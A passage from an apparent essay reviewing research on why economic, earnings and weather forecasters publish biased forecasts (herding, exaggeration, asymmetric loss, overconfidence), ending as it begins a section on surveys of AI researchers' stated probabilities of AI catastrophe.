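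A forecaster's move away from her colleagues' forecasts would be easier to interpret than a move toward them. Suppose she learns that 90% of her colleagues forecast lower growth than she did. If she lowers her forecast, she may be herding, but she may also have honestly concluded that her colleagues know something she doesn't. If she raises it, honest learning is an unlikely explanation, and a wish to stand out becomes more plausible.

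In *Peer Effects in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Dräger, Gründler and Potrafke (2025) ran a survey experiment with experts working in 135 countries and found that peers had sizable effects on the experts' expectations about the economy. These effects could come from learning or herding.

### Hiding the crowd on Estimize

The website Estimize, whose crowdsourced forecasts seem to have reduced bias among Wall Street analysts, used to show users each other's predictions. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied whether this helped.

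The first analysis used the site's records of which pages users had opened. Users who looked at other people's forecasts made more accurate forecasts themselves, but the average forecast was less accurate for companies where more users had looked. However, users chose whether to look, and those with little information of their own may have been more likely to look.

Da and Huang therefore worked with Estimize on an experiment in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid other Estimize forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had submitted their own. These "blind" users could still see the Wall Street consensus. The researchers paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see everything. They compared the two groups on 103 earnings announcements.

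Individual blind forecasts were less accurate by about 0.2 cents a share, but their average was closer to actual earnings than the average of the other forecasts in 62 of the 103 cases. If the two averages were equally good, the blind average would be closer in at least 62 cases about 2% of the time. Da and Huang report a probability below 0.01%, which doesn't match these counts.

An example shows how better individual forecasts can make a worse average. Suppose a company earns 100 cents a share. Two users working separately forecast 90 and 112, so their average is 101. If the second user sees the first forecast and moves halfway toward it, she publishes 101. Her own error falls from 12 cents to one, but the average falls to 95.5, and its error rises from one cent to 4.5. Da and Huang use an identity that describes this trade-off:

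squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

When users see one another's forecasts, both their average squared error and the variance of their forecasts shrink. If the variance shrinks more, the average forecast becomes less accurate, because people's mistakes cancel out less.

In a pilot covering 13 of the companies, Da and Huang also compared users' blind forecasts with the same users' revised forecasts after seeing other people's. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for ten companies, less accurate for two, and tied for one. But most of the differences were tiny. Hiding other people's forecasts reduced the error by a combined 3.2 cents at the ten companies and increased it by a combined 3.2 cents at the two, so the typical error hardly changed.

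Estimize found the results convincing enough to hide other users' forecasts from everyone at first, starting in November 2015. Its average then beat the Wall Street consensus 64% of the time, up from 57% before the experiment. Other things may have changed over the same period, so the improvement is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Da and Huang call the users' behaviour herding, but a user who moves toward other people's forecasts because they contain useful information is reporting honestly. The site's records suggest that users generally gave their own information too much weight. Those who hadn't looked at other forecasts gave it about 74% more than the efficient weight, and those who had looked, about 18% more.

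Users may have been overconfident or responding to the site's points system, which gave disproportionately large rewards for bold forecasts that proved right and large penalties for those that proved wrong. Da and Huang couldn't distinguish these explanations, because they controlled what users saw on the site but didn't know what private information users had.

Estimize's users were volunteers, about a third of them financial professionals, who competed for recognition and prizes such as an Apple Watch. They forecast quarterly earnings, so they soon learned how accurate they had been.

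### Contests with probability forecasts

Contests could also distort stated probabilities. The investment research site CXO Advisory summarises research concluding that forecasters who want to beat their rivals rationally state more extreme probabilities than they believe, and that the more competitive they are, the more they exaggerate.

Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a prize goes to whoever states the highest probability if it happens or the lowest if it doesn't. Forecasters who tie split the prize. If all ten say 70%, each can expect a tenth of the prize. If one of them says 71% instead, she wins the whole prize if the event happens, so her expected share rises to 70%. Her rivals then have reason to say 72%, and so on up to 100%.

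Once everyone says 100%, a forecaster who switches to 0% would win alone 30% of the time. In equilibrium, seven forecasters say 100% and three say 0%, and each again expects a tenth of the prize. The result resembles Laster and colleagues' publicity model, in which forecasters publish different numbers even though they agree.

The forecasters have become much less accurate, even though their ten forecasts still average 70%. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has a 70% chance of happening, someone who says 70% has an expected error of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for someone who says 100% and 0.70 for someone who says 0%.

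According to CXO Advisory's summary, decision-makers can correct for exaggeration by moving stated probabilities toward 50%. In the example, this improves a single forecast but makes the average less accurate. Moving each forecast halfway to 50% turns 100% into 75%, which is closer to what the forecaster believes, and turns the three forecasts of 0% into 25%. The average then falls from 70%, which was correct, to 60%.

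The incentive to exaggerate is unusually strong when forecasters compete on a single question. Over hundreds of questions, luck matters less, and someone who always said 0% or 100% would almost certainly lose to an honest rival.

Experimental evidence on this kind of exaggeration is scarce. Meloso and colleagues listed experiments on competing forecasters as a task for future research. The Estimize experiment offers a hint, though its users forecast earnings rather than probabilities. For a small number of companies with fewer than 15 contributors, forecasts could be more spread out when users saw one another's numbers. Da and Huang suggest that these users were deliberately moving away from the crowd, which makes more sense with few rivals.

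An experiment could distinguish overconfidence from exaggeration to win a prize. It would give every participant evidence that justifies a probability of exactly 70%, then pay some for their own accuracy and others only if they beat everyone else.

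## Forecasts tilted by unequal costs of error

Even a forecaster who is neither mistaken nor trying to impress anyone can be biased year after year if she faces asymmetric loss, meaning that errors in one direction harm her more than equal errors in the other.

### The best forecast when one error costs more

Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about growth form a bell curve with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. As in the earlier example, she advises a company that loses three times as much for each point her forecast is too high as for each point it is too low.

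To find her best forecast, imagine raising it slightly. If growth turns out lower than the forecast, the increase costs the client three units. If growth turns out higher, it saves one unit. These effects balance when growth is three times as likely to be above the forecast as below it:

chance that growth is below the best forecast = cost of too low / (cost of too low + cost of too high) = 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%

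The 25th percentile of her beliefs is 1.33%, so she publishes that. Her client can expect to lose about 20% less than if she had published 2%.

She isn't hiding anything, because a client who knows the costs and her uncertainty can add back the 0.67 points. But growth will exceed her forecasts by 0.67 points on average, and a researcher who assumes that both kinds of error cost the same would typically have enough evidence to call her biased after about a dozen yearly forecasts.

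Her adjustment also grows with her uncertainty. If the standard deviation is two points, she publishes 0.65%, which is 1.35 points below her mean. If her uncertainty rises this much whenever oil prices jump, her forecasts will on average be further below actual growth after a jump than at other times. She will then appear, on a standard test, to have neglected oil prices, even though she accounted for them correctly.

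### Estimating the costs from the forecasts

Researchers usually assume a *loss function*, a rule that gives the cost of each possible error, and then test whether forecasters are rational, meaning that they use their information efficiently. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, instead asked which loss function would make the forecasts rational. They used this family of functions:

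loss = α × |error|^p if the forecast was too low

loss = (1 − α) × |error|^p if the forecast was too high

The researcher chooses p and estimates α, which lies between 0 and 1. When p is 1, the loss is proportional to the size of the error, and when p is 2, it grows with the square of the error. When α is one half, overestimates and underestimates of the same size produce equal losses. The example uses p = 1 and α = 0.25. With p = 2 and the same α, the forecaster would publish 1.56%.

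The simplest estimate of α for squared errors uses only the forecaster's record of errors:

α = total error of forecasts that were too high / total error of all forecasts, ignoring signs

Suppose that over 20 years, a forecaster's overestimates totaled 8 points and her underestimates totaled 12. Her α is 8/(8 + 12), or 0.4, so she behaves as if forecasting too high were 1.5 times as bad as forecasting too low. Any record with errors in both directions yields some value of α, so this calculation can never show that she was irrational.

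Researchers test rationality by checking whether the same α fits in different circumstances. Suppose that in years after growth sped up, her forecasts were too high by a total of 2 points and too low by a total of 8, which gives an α of 0.2. In years after growth slowed, they were too high by 6 points and too low by 4, which gives 0.6. No single α fits both sets of years, so she probably misjudged what recent growth implied. Elliott and colleagues' test combines several such checks and rejects rationality if the values of α differ by more than chance explains. A rejection could also mean that her costs don't follow the assumed formula.

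### Growth and inflation in the SPF

The same economists applied the method to the Survey of Professional Forecasters in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005). They studied 108 forecasters who had each predicted growth in US output, not adjusted for inflation, in at least 20 quarters. Growth exceeded the forecasts by an annualised 0.60 percentage points on average, and 90 of the 108 forecasters underpredicted it on average.

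Under the usual assumption of symmetric squared-error loss, a standard test rejected rationality for 29 of the forecasters at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about five rejections. When Elliott and colleagues allowed for asymmetric loss, two typical versions of their test rejected rationality for only five to seven forecasters. Most estimates of the asymmetry parameter α were between 0.3 and 0.5, so for most forecasters, forecasting too high would have to be at most about 2.3 times as bad for them as forecasting too low. That much asymmetry is plausible, whereas estimates close to zero would have made asymmetric loss a much less convincing explanation.

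The results don't show that the forecasters were rational. Elliott and colleagues warn that their test can easily miss inefficiency in records this short. They also show that the standard test can miss mistakes when loss is asymmetric. A forecaster who is too optimistic but deliberately cautious may have an average error of zero, because the caution can offset the optimism.

The errors of the 90 forecasters who were too low aren't independent, because people forecasting in the same quarters faced the same surprises. Several years of unexpected inflation would have made almost everyone's forecasts too low, however they weighed high and low errors. But unexpected inflation probably isn't the whole explanation, because forecasts of inflation-adjusted growth also failed the symmetric test more often than chance would predict. Allowing for asymmetric loss again weakened the evidence against rationality.

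Wang and Lee (2014), in *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, applied the method to successive periods and found that the size and direction of the estimated asymmetry changed over time. The costs themselves may have changed, since a central bank might worry more about inflation in one decade and recession in the next. But honest errors that ran first one way and then the other would also change the estimated direction, because under this method any one-sided run of errors counts as a sign of unequal costs.

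Asymmetric loss can also make forecasters appear to disagree. Suppose two forecasters both expect inflation of 3%, with a standard deviation of one point. An overestimate harms the first three times as much as an equally large underestimate, and the reverse is true for the second. They publish 2.33% and 3.67%. If the standard deviation doubles, they publish 1.65% and 4.35%, so the gap also doubles. Capistrán and Timmermann (2009), in *Disagreement and Biases in Inflation Expectations*, used this mechanism to explain why forecasters disagree more about inflation when it is high and variable, and found the patterns it predicts in the SPF.

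### Analysts who forecast the median

Stock analysts' forecasts can look biased even if analysts are penalised equally for overestimates and underestimates of the same size. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of earning $2.00 a share and a 20% chance of taking a large write-off and earning $1.50. The mean is $1.90, but the median is $2.00. An analyst who wants to minimise her average squared error should publish the mean. If she wants to minimise the average size of her error, she should publish the median, and she will be 10 cents too optimistic on average.

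She may also seem to ignore information. If falling sales raise the chance of a write-off from 10% to 20%, the mean falls from $1.95 to $1.90, but the median, which is her forecast, stays at $2.00. Her errors are therefore larger on average when sales have fallen, and a regression that assumes she minimizes squared error will make it look as if she failed to use the sales figures.

Basu and Markov, in *Loss Function Assumptions in Rational Expectations Tests on Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts* (2004), argue that analysts probably try to minimise the size of their errors rather than the square. They reproduced most earlier findings that analysts use public information inefficiently when they ran ordinary regressions, which assume squared errors, but found almost no inefficiency when they ran regressions that fit the median.

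Clatworthy, Peel and Pope (2012), in *Are analysts' loss functions asymmetric?*, tested two competing explanations for analysts' optimism. If analysts publish the median, their optimism should depend on how lopsided the distribution of earnings is. If their costs of error are asymmetric, it should depend on how uncertain earnings are, because analysts adjust their forecasts more when uncertainty is greater. Clatworthy and colleagues found that uncertainty predicted analysts' bias, which supports asymmetric costs.

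However, Lim's model of analysts who trade optimism for access to managers also predicts more optimism about companies whose earnings are hard to forecast. If forecasting too low hurts an analyst more than forecasting too high, the most likely reason is that low forecasts annoy managers and bankers, so the analyst's asymmetric loss would itself be a partisan motive.

### A 20% chance of rain

The Weather Channel's precipitation forecasts are the closest verified parallel to public warnings about AI, because they give probabilities of something most people don't want. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared about 169,000 of these forecasts with rain and snow records from 42 American locations between November 2004 and January 2006. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the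 time. It made this forecast 4,930 times, so bad luck can't explain the difference. But its same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were about right.

In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) repeated the comparison at 734 weather stations and added forecasts from the National Weather Service, a government agency. The table shows next-day forecasts from both studies.

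| Forecaster and period | Season | Average stated chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Channel, 2004–2006 | October–March | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| Weather Channel, 2004–2006 | April–September | 26.2% | 19.8% |
| Weather Channel, 2008–2010 | October–March | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| Weather Channel, 2008–2010 | April–September | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| National Weather Service, 2008–2010 | October–March | 20.1% | 21.8% |
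| National Weather Service, 2008–2010 | April–September | 18.9% | 22.0% |

The Weather Channel overstated the chance of rain in both periods, while the government agency understated it. At least some of the understatement arose because the agency's website generally didn't show probabilities of 10% or less, and Bickel and colleagues counted each blank as 0%. Incentives may also explain part of the difference, since a commercial channel needs viewers.

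The channel's bias at low probabilities was also smaller in the later data, which covered forecasts from one to nine days ahead. In four Midwestern states, Bickel and colleagues found that it rained after 14% of forecasts of a 20% chance of rain, and their table for California and Nevada gives 16%.

Nate Silver, a statistician and writer, attributes the bias to incentives. In a book passage reproduced by Econlib, he writes that the channel deliberately overstated low probabilities and was willing to admit it. Viewers get angry when unexpected rain ruins a picnic, but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Silver's article *The weatherman is not a moron* (2012) reports that Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told him an unbiased forecast would probably get it into trouble.

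Bickel and Kim, who also consulted Rose, suggest a more mundane cause. The channel's meteorologists changed the probabilities indirectly, by editing a description, such as from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then made the smallest adjustments needed to match the new description. It counted any probability below 30% as dry weather, so it seems to have treated 5% and 20% as almost equivalent.

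A fixed ratio of costs doesn't fit the data. Suppose the forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between her stated probability and the outcome, multiplied by w on rainy days. Her best stated probability then satisfies:

stated odds = w × honest odds

Turning 5.5% into 20% requires a w of about 4.3. The same w would turn an honest 13% into 40%, but it rained about 40% of the time when the channel said 40%. Silver's explanation could still be right if viewers blame the channel only when the forecast was low enough for them to leave their umbrellas at home. The software explanation also fits, because the problem was concentrated around and below the cutoff for dry weather.

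Overstating a probability is harder to justify than lowering a growth forecast. A cautious growth forecast may help the client because a single figure can't convey the risk of a slump. A probability already conveys the risk, so viewers can decide for themselves what to do about it. If a weather channel reports a 5.5% chance of rain as 20%, someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is at least 10% will carry one they would otherwise have left at home.

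Bickel and colleagues also report that the channel avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed viewers would take it to mean that the forecasters didn't know. Since it rained on only about one day in five, a 50% chance would have been a strong warning. The channel changed its probabilities because of how viewers would interpret them, even though this made the forecasts worse.

### Telling costs from incentives

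Unequal costs and strategic incentives can be mathematically identical. Suppose an employer fines a forecaster the square of her error and pays her one unit for every percentage point of growth she predicts. She should publish half a point above her honest forecast. Define the error as growth minus the forecast. Since she can't affect growth itself, her incentives are the same as if she faced this loss function:

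loss = error² + error

If the forecaster's uncertainty has a standard deviation of one point, Elliott and colleagues' method would estimate an α of about 0.78. A researcher would take this to mean that forecasting too low is about three and a half times as bad for her as forecasting too high, when in fact she forecasts high because her employer pays her to be optimistic.

The shape of the loss function is also uncertain. The forecaster who published 1.33% because overestimates hurt her three times as much as underestimates would publish the same number if the harm grew with the square of the error and overestimates hurt her five and a half times as much. Patton and Timmermann showed that researchers can test whether forecasts are optimal without knowing the loss function, but only if they make assumptions about how the outcome behaves. Such a test could show that a forecaster misused her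 information, but not whether her loss function reflected her clients' losses or her employer's rewards.

Unequal costs push a forecast in the same direction wherever the consensus lies, so they can't explain herding or exaggeration. A forecaster with unequal costs also adjusts more when she is less certain, while the forecaster with the bonus adds half a point however uncertain she is. Comparing forecasts made under different levels of uncertainty can therefore help to separate these two explanations.

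Bias that varies with the employer is more ambiguous. Elliott and colleagues examined 33 members of the Livingston survey and expected academics to have the most symmetric costs, because they don't forecast for a particular firm. The estimates of α were closer to one half for academics than for economists in industry or banking. At the 10% level, the test rejected rationality with symmetric loss for none of the six academics, one of the 12 industrial economists and six of the 15 bankers. But banks may differ from universities both in what errors cost them and in what they reward their economists for publishing. The samples are also tiny, with as few as ten forecasts per person.

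Changes in a forecast's audience are more useful evidence when the harm from an error stays the same. An investor who relies on an earnings forecast loses as much from an error whether or not a database names the analyst. Yet Lin found that analysts became less optimistic when a database stopped naming them. Optimism also fell after company filings went online, which made forecasts easier to check but didn't reduce investors' losses from errors. Such losses don't easily explain either change.

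Anonymity can still remove one genuine cost of error, public embarrassment. If a forecaster lowers her growth forecasts because newspapers mock economists who miss recessions, she may stop when her forecasts are anonymous, even though no one rewarded her for pessimism. To distinguish fear of embarrassment from a reward for pessimism, researchers would need to know what happens to her after each kind of error. Elliott and colleagues call for data on what errors of different sizes and directions cost forecasters.

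## Overconfidence, differing beliefs or strategy

A forecaster may be too low year after year because erring high would be worse for her than erring low. That doesn't easily explain why individual members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) tend to be too high after raising their forecasts and too low after cutting them. Economists have attributed this pattern both to overconfidence and to a wish to stand out.

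### Individuals move too far, the average too little

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, asked whether the latest change in the consensus forecast predicts its remaining error. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, asked the same about each individual's forecast. Both used this regression:

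outcome − new forecast = constant + β × (new forecast − previous forecast) + error

If β is positive, outcomes tend to lie beyond the new forecast in the direction of the change, which means forecasts changed too little, while a negative β means they changed too much. An individual forecaster who uses her information efficiently should have a β of zero, because she knows how much she has just changed her forecast and could correct any error the change predicts.

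In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas ran both versions on the SPF's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts. β was 1.12 for the average forecast and −0.20 for individual forecasts. When an individual raised her forecast by one percentage point, about a fifth of the increase was typically a mistake.

Both results can occur together. In the growth example, honest forecasts average 3% when growth turns out to be 4%, so β for the average is positive even though nobody made a mistake. Each forecaster had to allow for the noise in her own evidence, and that noise cancels only in the average, which she couldn't see when she made her forecast.

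| Forecasters in the example | Weight on own evidence | β for individuals | β for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | 0.366 | +0.37 | 1.73 |
| Honest | 0.500 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Exaggerating or overconfident | 0.618 | −0.19 | 0.62 |

A negative β for individuals counts against herding, but exaggeration and overconfidence produce the same value.

Data errors may also explain some of the result for individual forecasters. If a forecaster types 4% when she means 3%, her revision is a point too high and the outcome minus her forecast is a point too low. Such errors make β negative without any overreaction. When Gemmi and Valchev removed outliers more strictly, their estimates for individuals became noisier and moved much closer to zero.

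### The case for honest error

Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, tested a model in which clients judge forecasters partly by the pattern of their successive forecasts. In the model, weak forecasters bias their forecasts to imitate the pattern typical of able ones. Ehrbeck and Waldmann found the reverse in forecasts of the Treasury bill rate, which were biased in directions typical of forecasters with large errors.

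This is good evidence against the idea that forecasters imitate their best colleagues, but weaker evidence against a contest or publicity motive, because someone who wants to win a prize or be quoted may accept larger errors.

Broer and Kohlhas make a fuller case for overconfidence by testing whether public information predicts forecasters' errors. In a simple contest it shouldn't, because a forecaster who exaggerates will forecast too high when her own evidence lies above the public estimate and too low when it lies below, and these errors cancel whatever the public estimate is. But SPF inflation forecasts tended to be too high when the previous quarter's consensus had been high, as if forecasters had overreacted to it. Forecasters also seemed to underreact to other public information, such as changes in the exchange rate and the unemployment rate. A theory in which people overreact to all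 news doesn't fit this mix of overreaction and underreaction either.

Broer and Kohlhas explain it by supposing that forecasters overrate their own evidence and think it is better than their colleagues'. Suppose the consensus rises by half a point. A forecaster who knows that her colleagues give their evidence half weight will infer that their evidence rose by one point. If she thinks they know so little that they give it only a quarter weight, she will infer a rise of two points and overreact. But she will also trust the consensus less, which pushes her to underreact. In the model, the push to overreact is stronger when the public information is precise, and Broer and Kohlhas found that forecasters did overreact more to the more precise indicators.

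Their best evidence comes from the probabilities that SPF panelists also give for ranges of inflation, from which researchers can calculate 95% confidence intervals. Inflation fell inside these intervals only 72% to 85% of the time, depending on the method. A wish to win wouldn't by itself cause so many misses. In the growth example, if a contestant put an interval of honest width around her exaggerated 3.24%, the outcome would still fall inside it 94% of the time. Forecasters might narrow their ranges to look knowledgeable, but the SPF doesn't name them, and they are less likely to have a published range to copy than a published point forecast.

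If publicity caused the overreaction, the overreaction should vary between employers, as boldness did in Laster and colleagues' study. But Broer and Kohlhas estimated the same β, −0.38, for inflation forecasts from financial firms and from other firms. The comparison is rough, because non-financial firms include consultants and manufacturers, which have very different reasons to seek attention.

The SPF questionnaire prints the latest official figures beside the spaces for new forecasts, so panelists can hardly miss them. Each panelist had forecast those figures the quarter before, so Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, could calculate how much each figure surprised each panelist. They then divided every forecast revision into a part due to these surprises, a part due to the panelist's previous forecast, and a remainder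 that they attribute to private information.

Forecasters reacted too strongly to the remainder for nearly all variables, reacted too little to the official figures for most, and stayed too close to their previous forecasts for all of them. Overconfidence in private information would produce all three patterns. A forecaster who overrates her evidence will also overrate her previous forecast, which rests on earlier evidence of the same kind, and so will give too little weight to official figures.

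Adam and colleagues' model matches the data only if forecasters underestimate the standard deviation of the noise in their evidence by a factor of two to five. Even a factor of two is a large error. In the growth example, it would lead a forecaster to give her evidence 80% of the weight instead of 50%, and to publish a forecast of 3.6%.

This factor describes how much weight forecasters give their evidence, but not whether they believe the evidence deserves that weight. Despite the paper's title, Adam and colleagues say they don't explain why forecasters rely too much on private information. They list a wish to stand out as one possible reason.

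### Beliefs that differ from the start

Forecasters may also disagree because they began with different views. Patton and Timmermann found in *Why Do Forecasters Disagree?* (2010) that forecasts differed most at long horizons, where private information helps little, and that the differences persisted. They concluded that forecasters had different prior beliefs or different models of the economy.

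Differing beliefs can look like exaggeration. Suppose one economist believes growth always returns to 3% and another believes it always returns to 1%. In a year without news, each publishes her own figure. If growth averages 2%, the first economist is usually too high and the second too low, just as if both had exaggerated their distance from a 2% consensus. But neither is forecasting strategically or overrating new evidence.

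Following the same people over time helps to separate these cases. The optimist's errors keep the same direction, while someone who exaggerates her evidence is too high in some years and too low in others. The regressions for individuals allow each forecaster a constant tendency toward optimism or pessimism. This removes the simplest version of the problem but not all of it, because people's beliefs about the long run can drift.

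### The case for strategy

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who Herds?*, used only the direction of each forecast error to test whether stock analysts herd towards the consensus or exaggerate their differences from it. If an analyst publishes the median of her beliefs, earnings are equally likely to land above or below her forecast, wherever the consensus is. When her forecast is above the consensus, earnings will exceed it more than half the time if she has herded and fall short more than half the time if she has exaggerated. These directions reverse for forecasts below the consensus, so averaging the two cases largely removes the effect of general optimism. Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts exaggerated, overshooting the consensus in the direction of their private information.

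Marinovic and colleagues' estimate from *Business Week* supports the same conclusion, since forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27 when it deserved 0.13. As a rough check, their formula for a pure contest implies that forecasters who care only about winning should give this information a weight of about 0.32. The estimate of 0.27 lies between 0.13 and 0.32, as it should if forecasters mainly want to win but care somewhat about their reputations.

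Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence could also produce the weight of 0.27. Forecasters would sincerely give their evidence that weight if they thought it was about two and a half times as precise as it was. Adam and colleagues estimate a larger error for the SPF, with even the low end of their range corresponding to a fourfold error in precision.

Gemmi and Valchev tried to separate the theories by looking at how forecasters use public information. They assume that SPF panelists reuse their public forecasts, so the motives that shape those forecasts affect the anonymous survey as well. In their model, a forecaster tries to minimise:

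(forecast − outcome)² − λ × (forecast − average forecast)²

A forecaster gains from standing out if λ is positive and from conforming if it is negative. Suppose everyone starts from a shared estimate of 2%, a new official figure points to 3%, and one forecaster's private evidence points to 4%. If all three are equally precise, her honest forecast is 3%. If λ is 0.5, she gives her own evidence half the weight and the other two a quarter each, and publishes 3.25%. She gives the official figure less weight because everyone has seen it, so following it wouldn't set her apart.

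To test this, Gemmi and Valchev added a second term to the regression for individuals:

outcome − new forecast = constant + β₁ × (new forecast − previous forecast) + β₂ × (last consensus − previous forecast) + error

The last consensus became public after forecasters had submitted their previous forecasts, so it was news to them. A positive β₂ means they gave it too little weight relative to their other information. β₂ was positive and statistically significant for all 15 variables, while β₁ was usually negative. For economic growth, β₂ was 0.57. Suppose two forecasters revise by the same amount, but one's previous forecast was a point below the last consensus and the other's matched it. On average, the outcome would exceed the first forecaster's new forecast by 0.57 points more than it exceeded the second's.

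### Two findings about the same consensus

Broer and Kohlhas find that forecasters overreact to the last consensus for inflation, while Gemmi and Valchev find that they underreact to it. The two pairs measure different things. Suppose three forecasters predicted inflation of 3%, 4% and 5% last quarter, so the consensus was 4%. This quarter they predict 3.2%, 4% and 4.8%, and inflation turns out to be 3.5%.

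The forecasts average half a point too high after a high consensus. If this happened regularly, Broer and Kohlhas would call it overreaction. But the forecaster who had been below the consensus is too low, and the one who had been above it is too high. Both would have done better to move a little closer to the consensus, which is underreaction in Gemmi and Valchev's sense. Forecasters can therefore move too far with the consensus as a group and still stay too far apart from one another.

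The harder problem is that β₂ can't distinguish a wish to stand out from the simplest kind of overconfidence. In Gemmi and Valchev's basic model, a strategic forecaster publishes exactly what an honest one would publish if she believed:

precision of her own evidence = true precision / (1 − λ)

When λ is 0.5, this means she thinks her evidence is twice as precise as it is. Evidence that precise would deserve half the weight, leaving a quarter each for the shared estimate and the official figure, so she would sincerely publish 3.25%. The test counts against theories in which people overreact equally to all news, but Gemmi and Valchev acknowledge that it doesn't rule out that people overrate private information in particular.

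They therefore look for other differences, and find that forecasters underweight the last consensus more than they underweight the latest official figure, as they would if they were trying to stand out from their rivals. But a forecaster who thinks her colleagues are poorly informed would also discount their average more than an official statistic, so this evidence doesn't show which explanation is right either.

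### Is the Federal Reserve a fair control?

Gemmi and Valchev's main argument against overconfidence as the explanation is that the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts don't show the same biases. But the Fed's forecasts significantly underreact to the last consensus for three of the 11 variables, including consumer price inflation, which Gemmi and Valchev don't mention as an exception. The β₂ for consumer price inflation is 1.11 in the Fed's forecasts, compared with 0.68 in the SPF.

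Many of the other estimates are imprecise. For inflation measured by the GDP price index, β₂ is 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 1.1, which includes both zero and the SPF's 0.81. The evidence is better for β₁. For most variables, the Fed's estimates differ clearly from the SPF's negative values, so its staff do seem to avoid overreacting to their own news.

That difference could still come from teamwork rather than incentives. The staff may also know more than the private forecasters. If so, they would learn little from the last consensus, and a test for whether they neglected it would detect little even if they had. Economists who forecast alone and without an audience would make a fairer comparison.

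The debate remains open. Gemmi and Valchev still attribute the biases to strategic incentives in their 2026 study in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, which published the study by Adam and colleagues in 2025.

### Do past biases predict future errors?

Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, question whether many of these biases are stable enough to need a theory. Researchers usually estimate a bias from decades of data at once, which gives them hindsight the forecasters didn't have. Eva and Winkler instead estimated each bias from the data available at the time and used it to correct the next forecast. They found that many of the corrections would have made the forecasts worse.

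A real bias can fail this test if there are too few early data to measure it well. Eva and Winkler think it more likely that the biases change over time. If so, a fixed incentive or a fixed degree of overconfidence cannot fully explain them.

Two biases remained. Forecasts of interest rates had a persistent average error, which Eva and Winkler suggest could come from rigid beliefs about where rates would settle in the long run. Individual forecasts were also too widely spread around their average, and Eva and Winkler suggest strategy as a possible explanation.

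Their forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and longer ones may behave differently. Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, studied average forecasts for 89 countries, up to ten years ahead. The average changed too little at horizons of one year or less, but too much at two years or more, and the overreaction grew with the horizon. They report that using these patterns did improve forecasts out of sample, especially at long horizons.

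Neither overconfidence in private evidence nor a contest among forecasters easily explains why the average forecast would overreact. In the simple models, individuals still give their own evidence less than full weight, so the average forecast moves less than the outcome. Halperin and Mazlish think their results fit better with laboratory evidence that people overreact in their beliefs about the long-run average of the variable they are forecasting.

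### What holds whichever theory is right

The firmest of these findings is that individual forecasts are spread too widely. This pattern appears in the SPF and in Eva and Winkler's stricter test, and Bernhardt and colleagues found something similar among stock analysts. Most of these forecasts would have been more accurate if they had been somewhat closer to the consensus. It is therefore hard to argue that economists or analysts herd as a group, although some may, such as inexperienced analysts who fear for their jobs.

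The cause of the excess spread is much less certain. The best evidence of deliberate misreporting in published forecasts comes from stock analysts who became anonymous or whose claims became easier to check, and it concerns the partisan motive. Researchers haven't shown that a contest or publicity motive causes forecasters to overweight their own evidence.

The uncertainty matters little to someone who only wants an accurate average. If everyone in the growth example exaggerates and growth is 4%, the average forecast is 3.24%, which is closer to the truth than 3%. The noise in people's evidence cancels out in the average, but the extra weight they put on that evidence remains. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the average squared error of the consensus growth forecast would be 46% larger if panelists reported honestly. Overconfidence would improve the average in the same way.

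The cause matters to anyone who wants to know how much experts disagree. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that forecasters' true disagreement is 20% to 80% lower than the disagreement in their published forecasts, although the reductions in their detailed results range from 18% to 98%. These figures appear to describe variances. If so, the 55% reduction for growth forecasts lowers the standard deviation by only about a third.

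Gemmi and Valchev assume that forecasters are rational, so they attribute all the excess weight on private evidence to strategy. If forecasters are overconfident, or started from different beliefs, they disagree as much as their forecasts suggest. The highest estimates are also hard to believe, since they imply that economists almost entirely agree about future government spending but publish widely different forecasts of it. The model also produces much less underweighting of the last consensus than the data show, with a β₂ for growth of 0.13 instead of 0.57. Gemmi and Valchev take this as a sign that their estimates are conservative, but it could also mean that the forecasts differ because forecasters started from different beliefs, which the model leaves out.

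## What experts have said about the probability of AI catastrophe

An expert's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, often called *p(doom)*, usually becomes public either in a survey that publishes many experts' answers without names or in a statement the expert makes under their own name. Economic forecasters may report differently when nobody can identify them, so AI experts might too. This is hard to test because the surveys and public statements seldom concern the same event, let alone the same people.

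### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For each of the last two rounds, it invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. It asked many of them what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly "permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This version of the question had no time limit.

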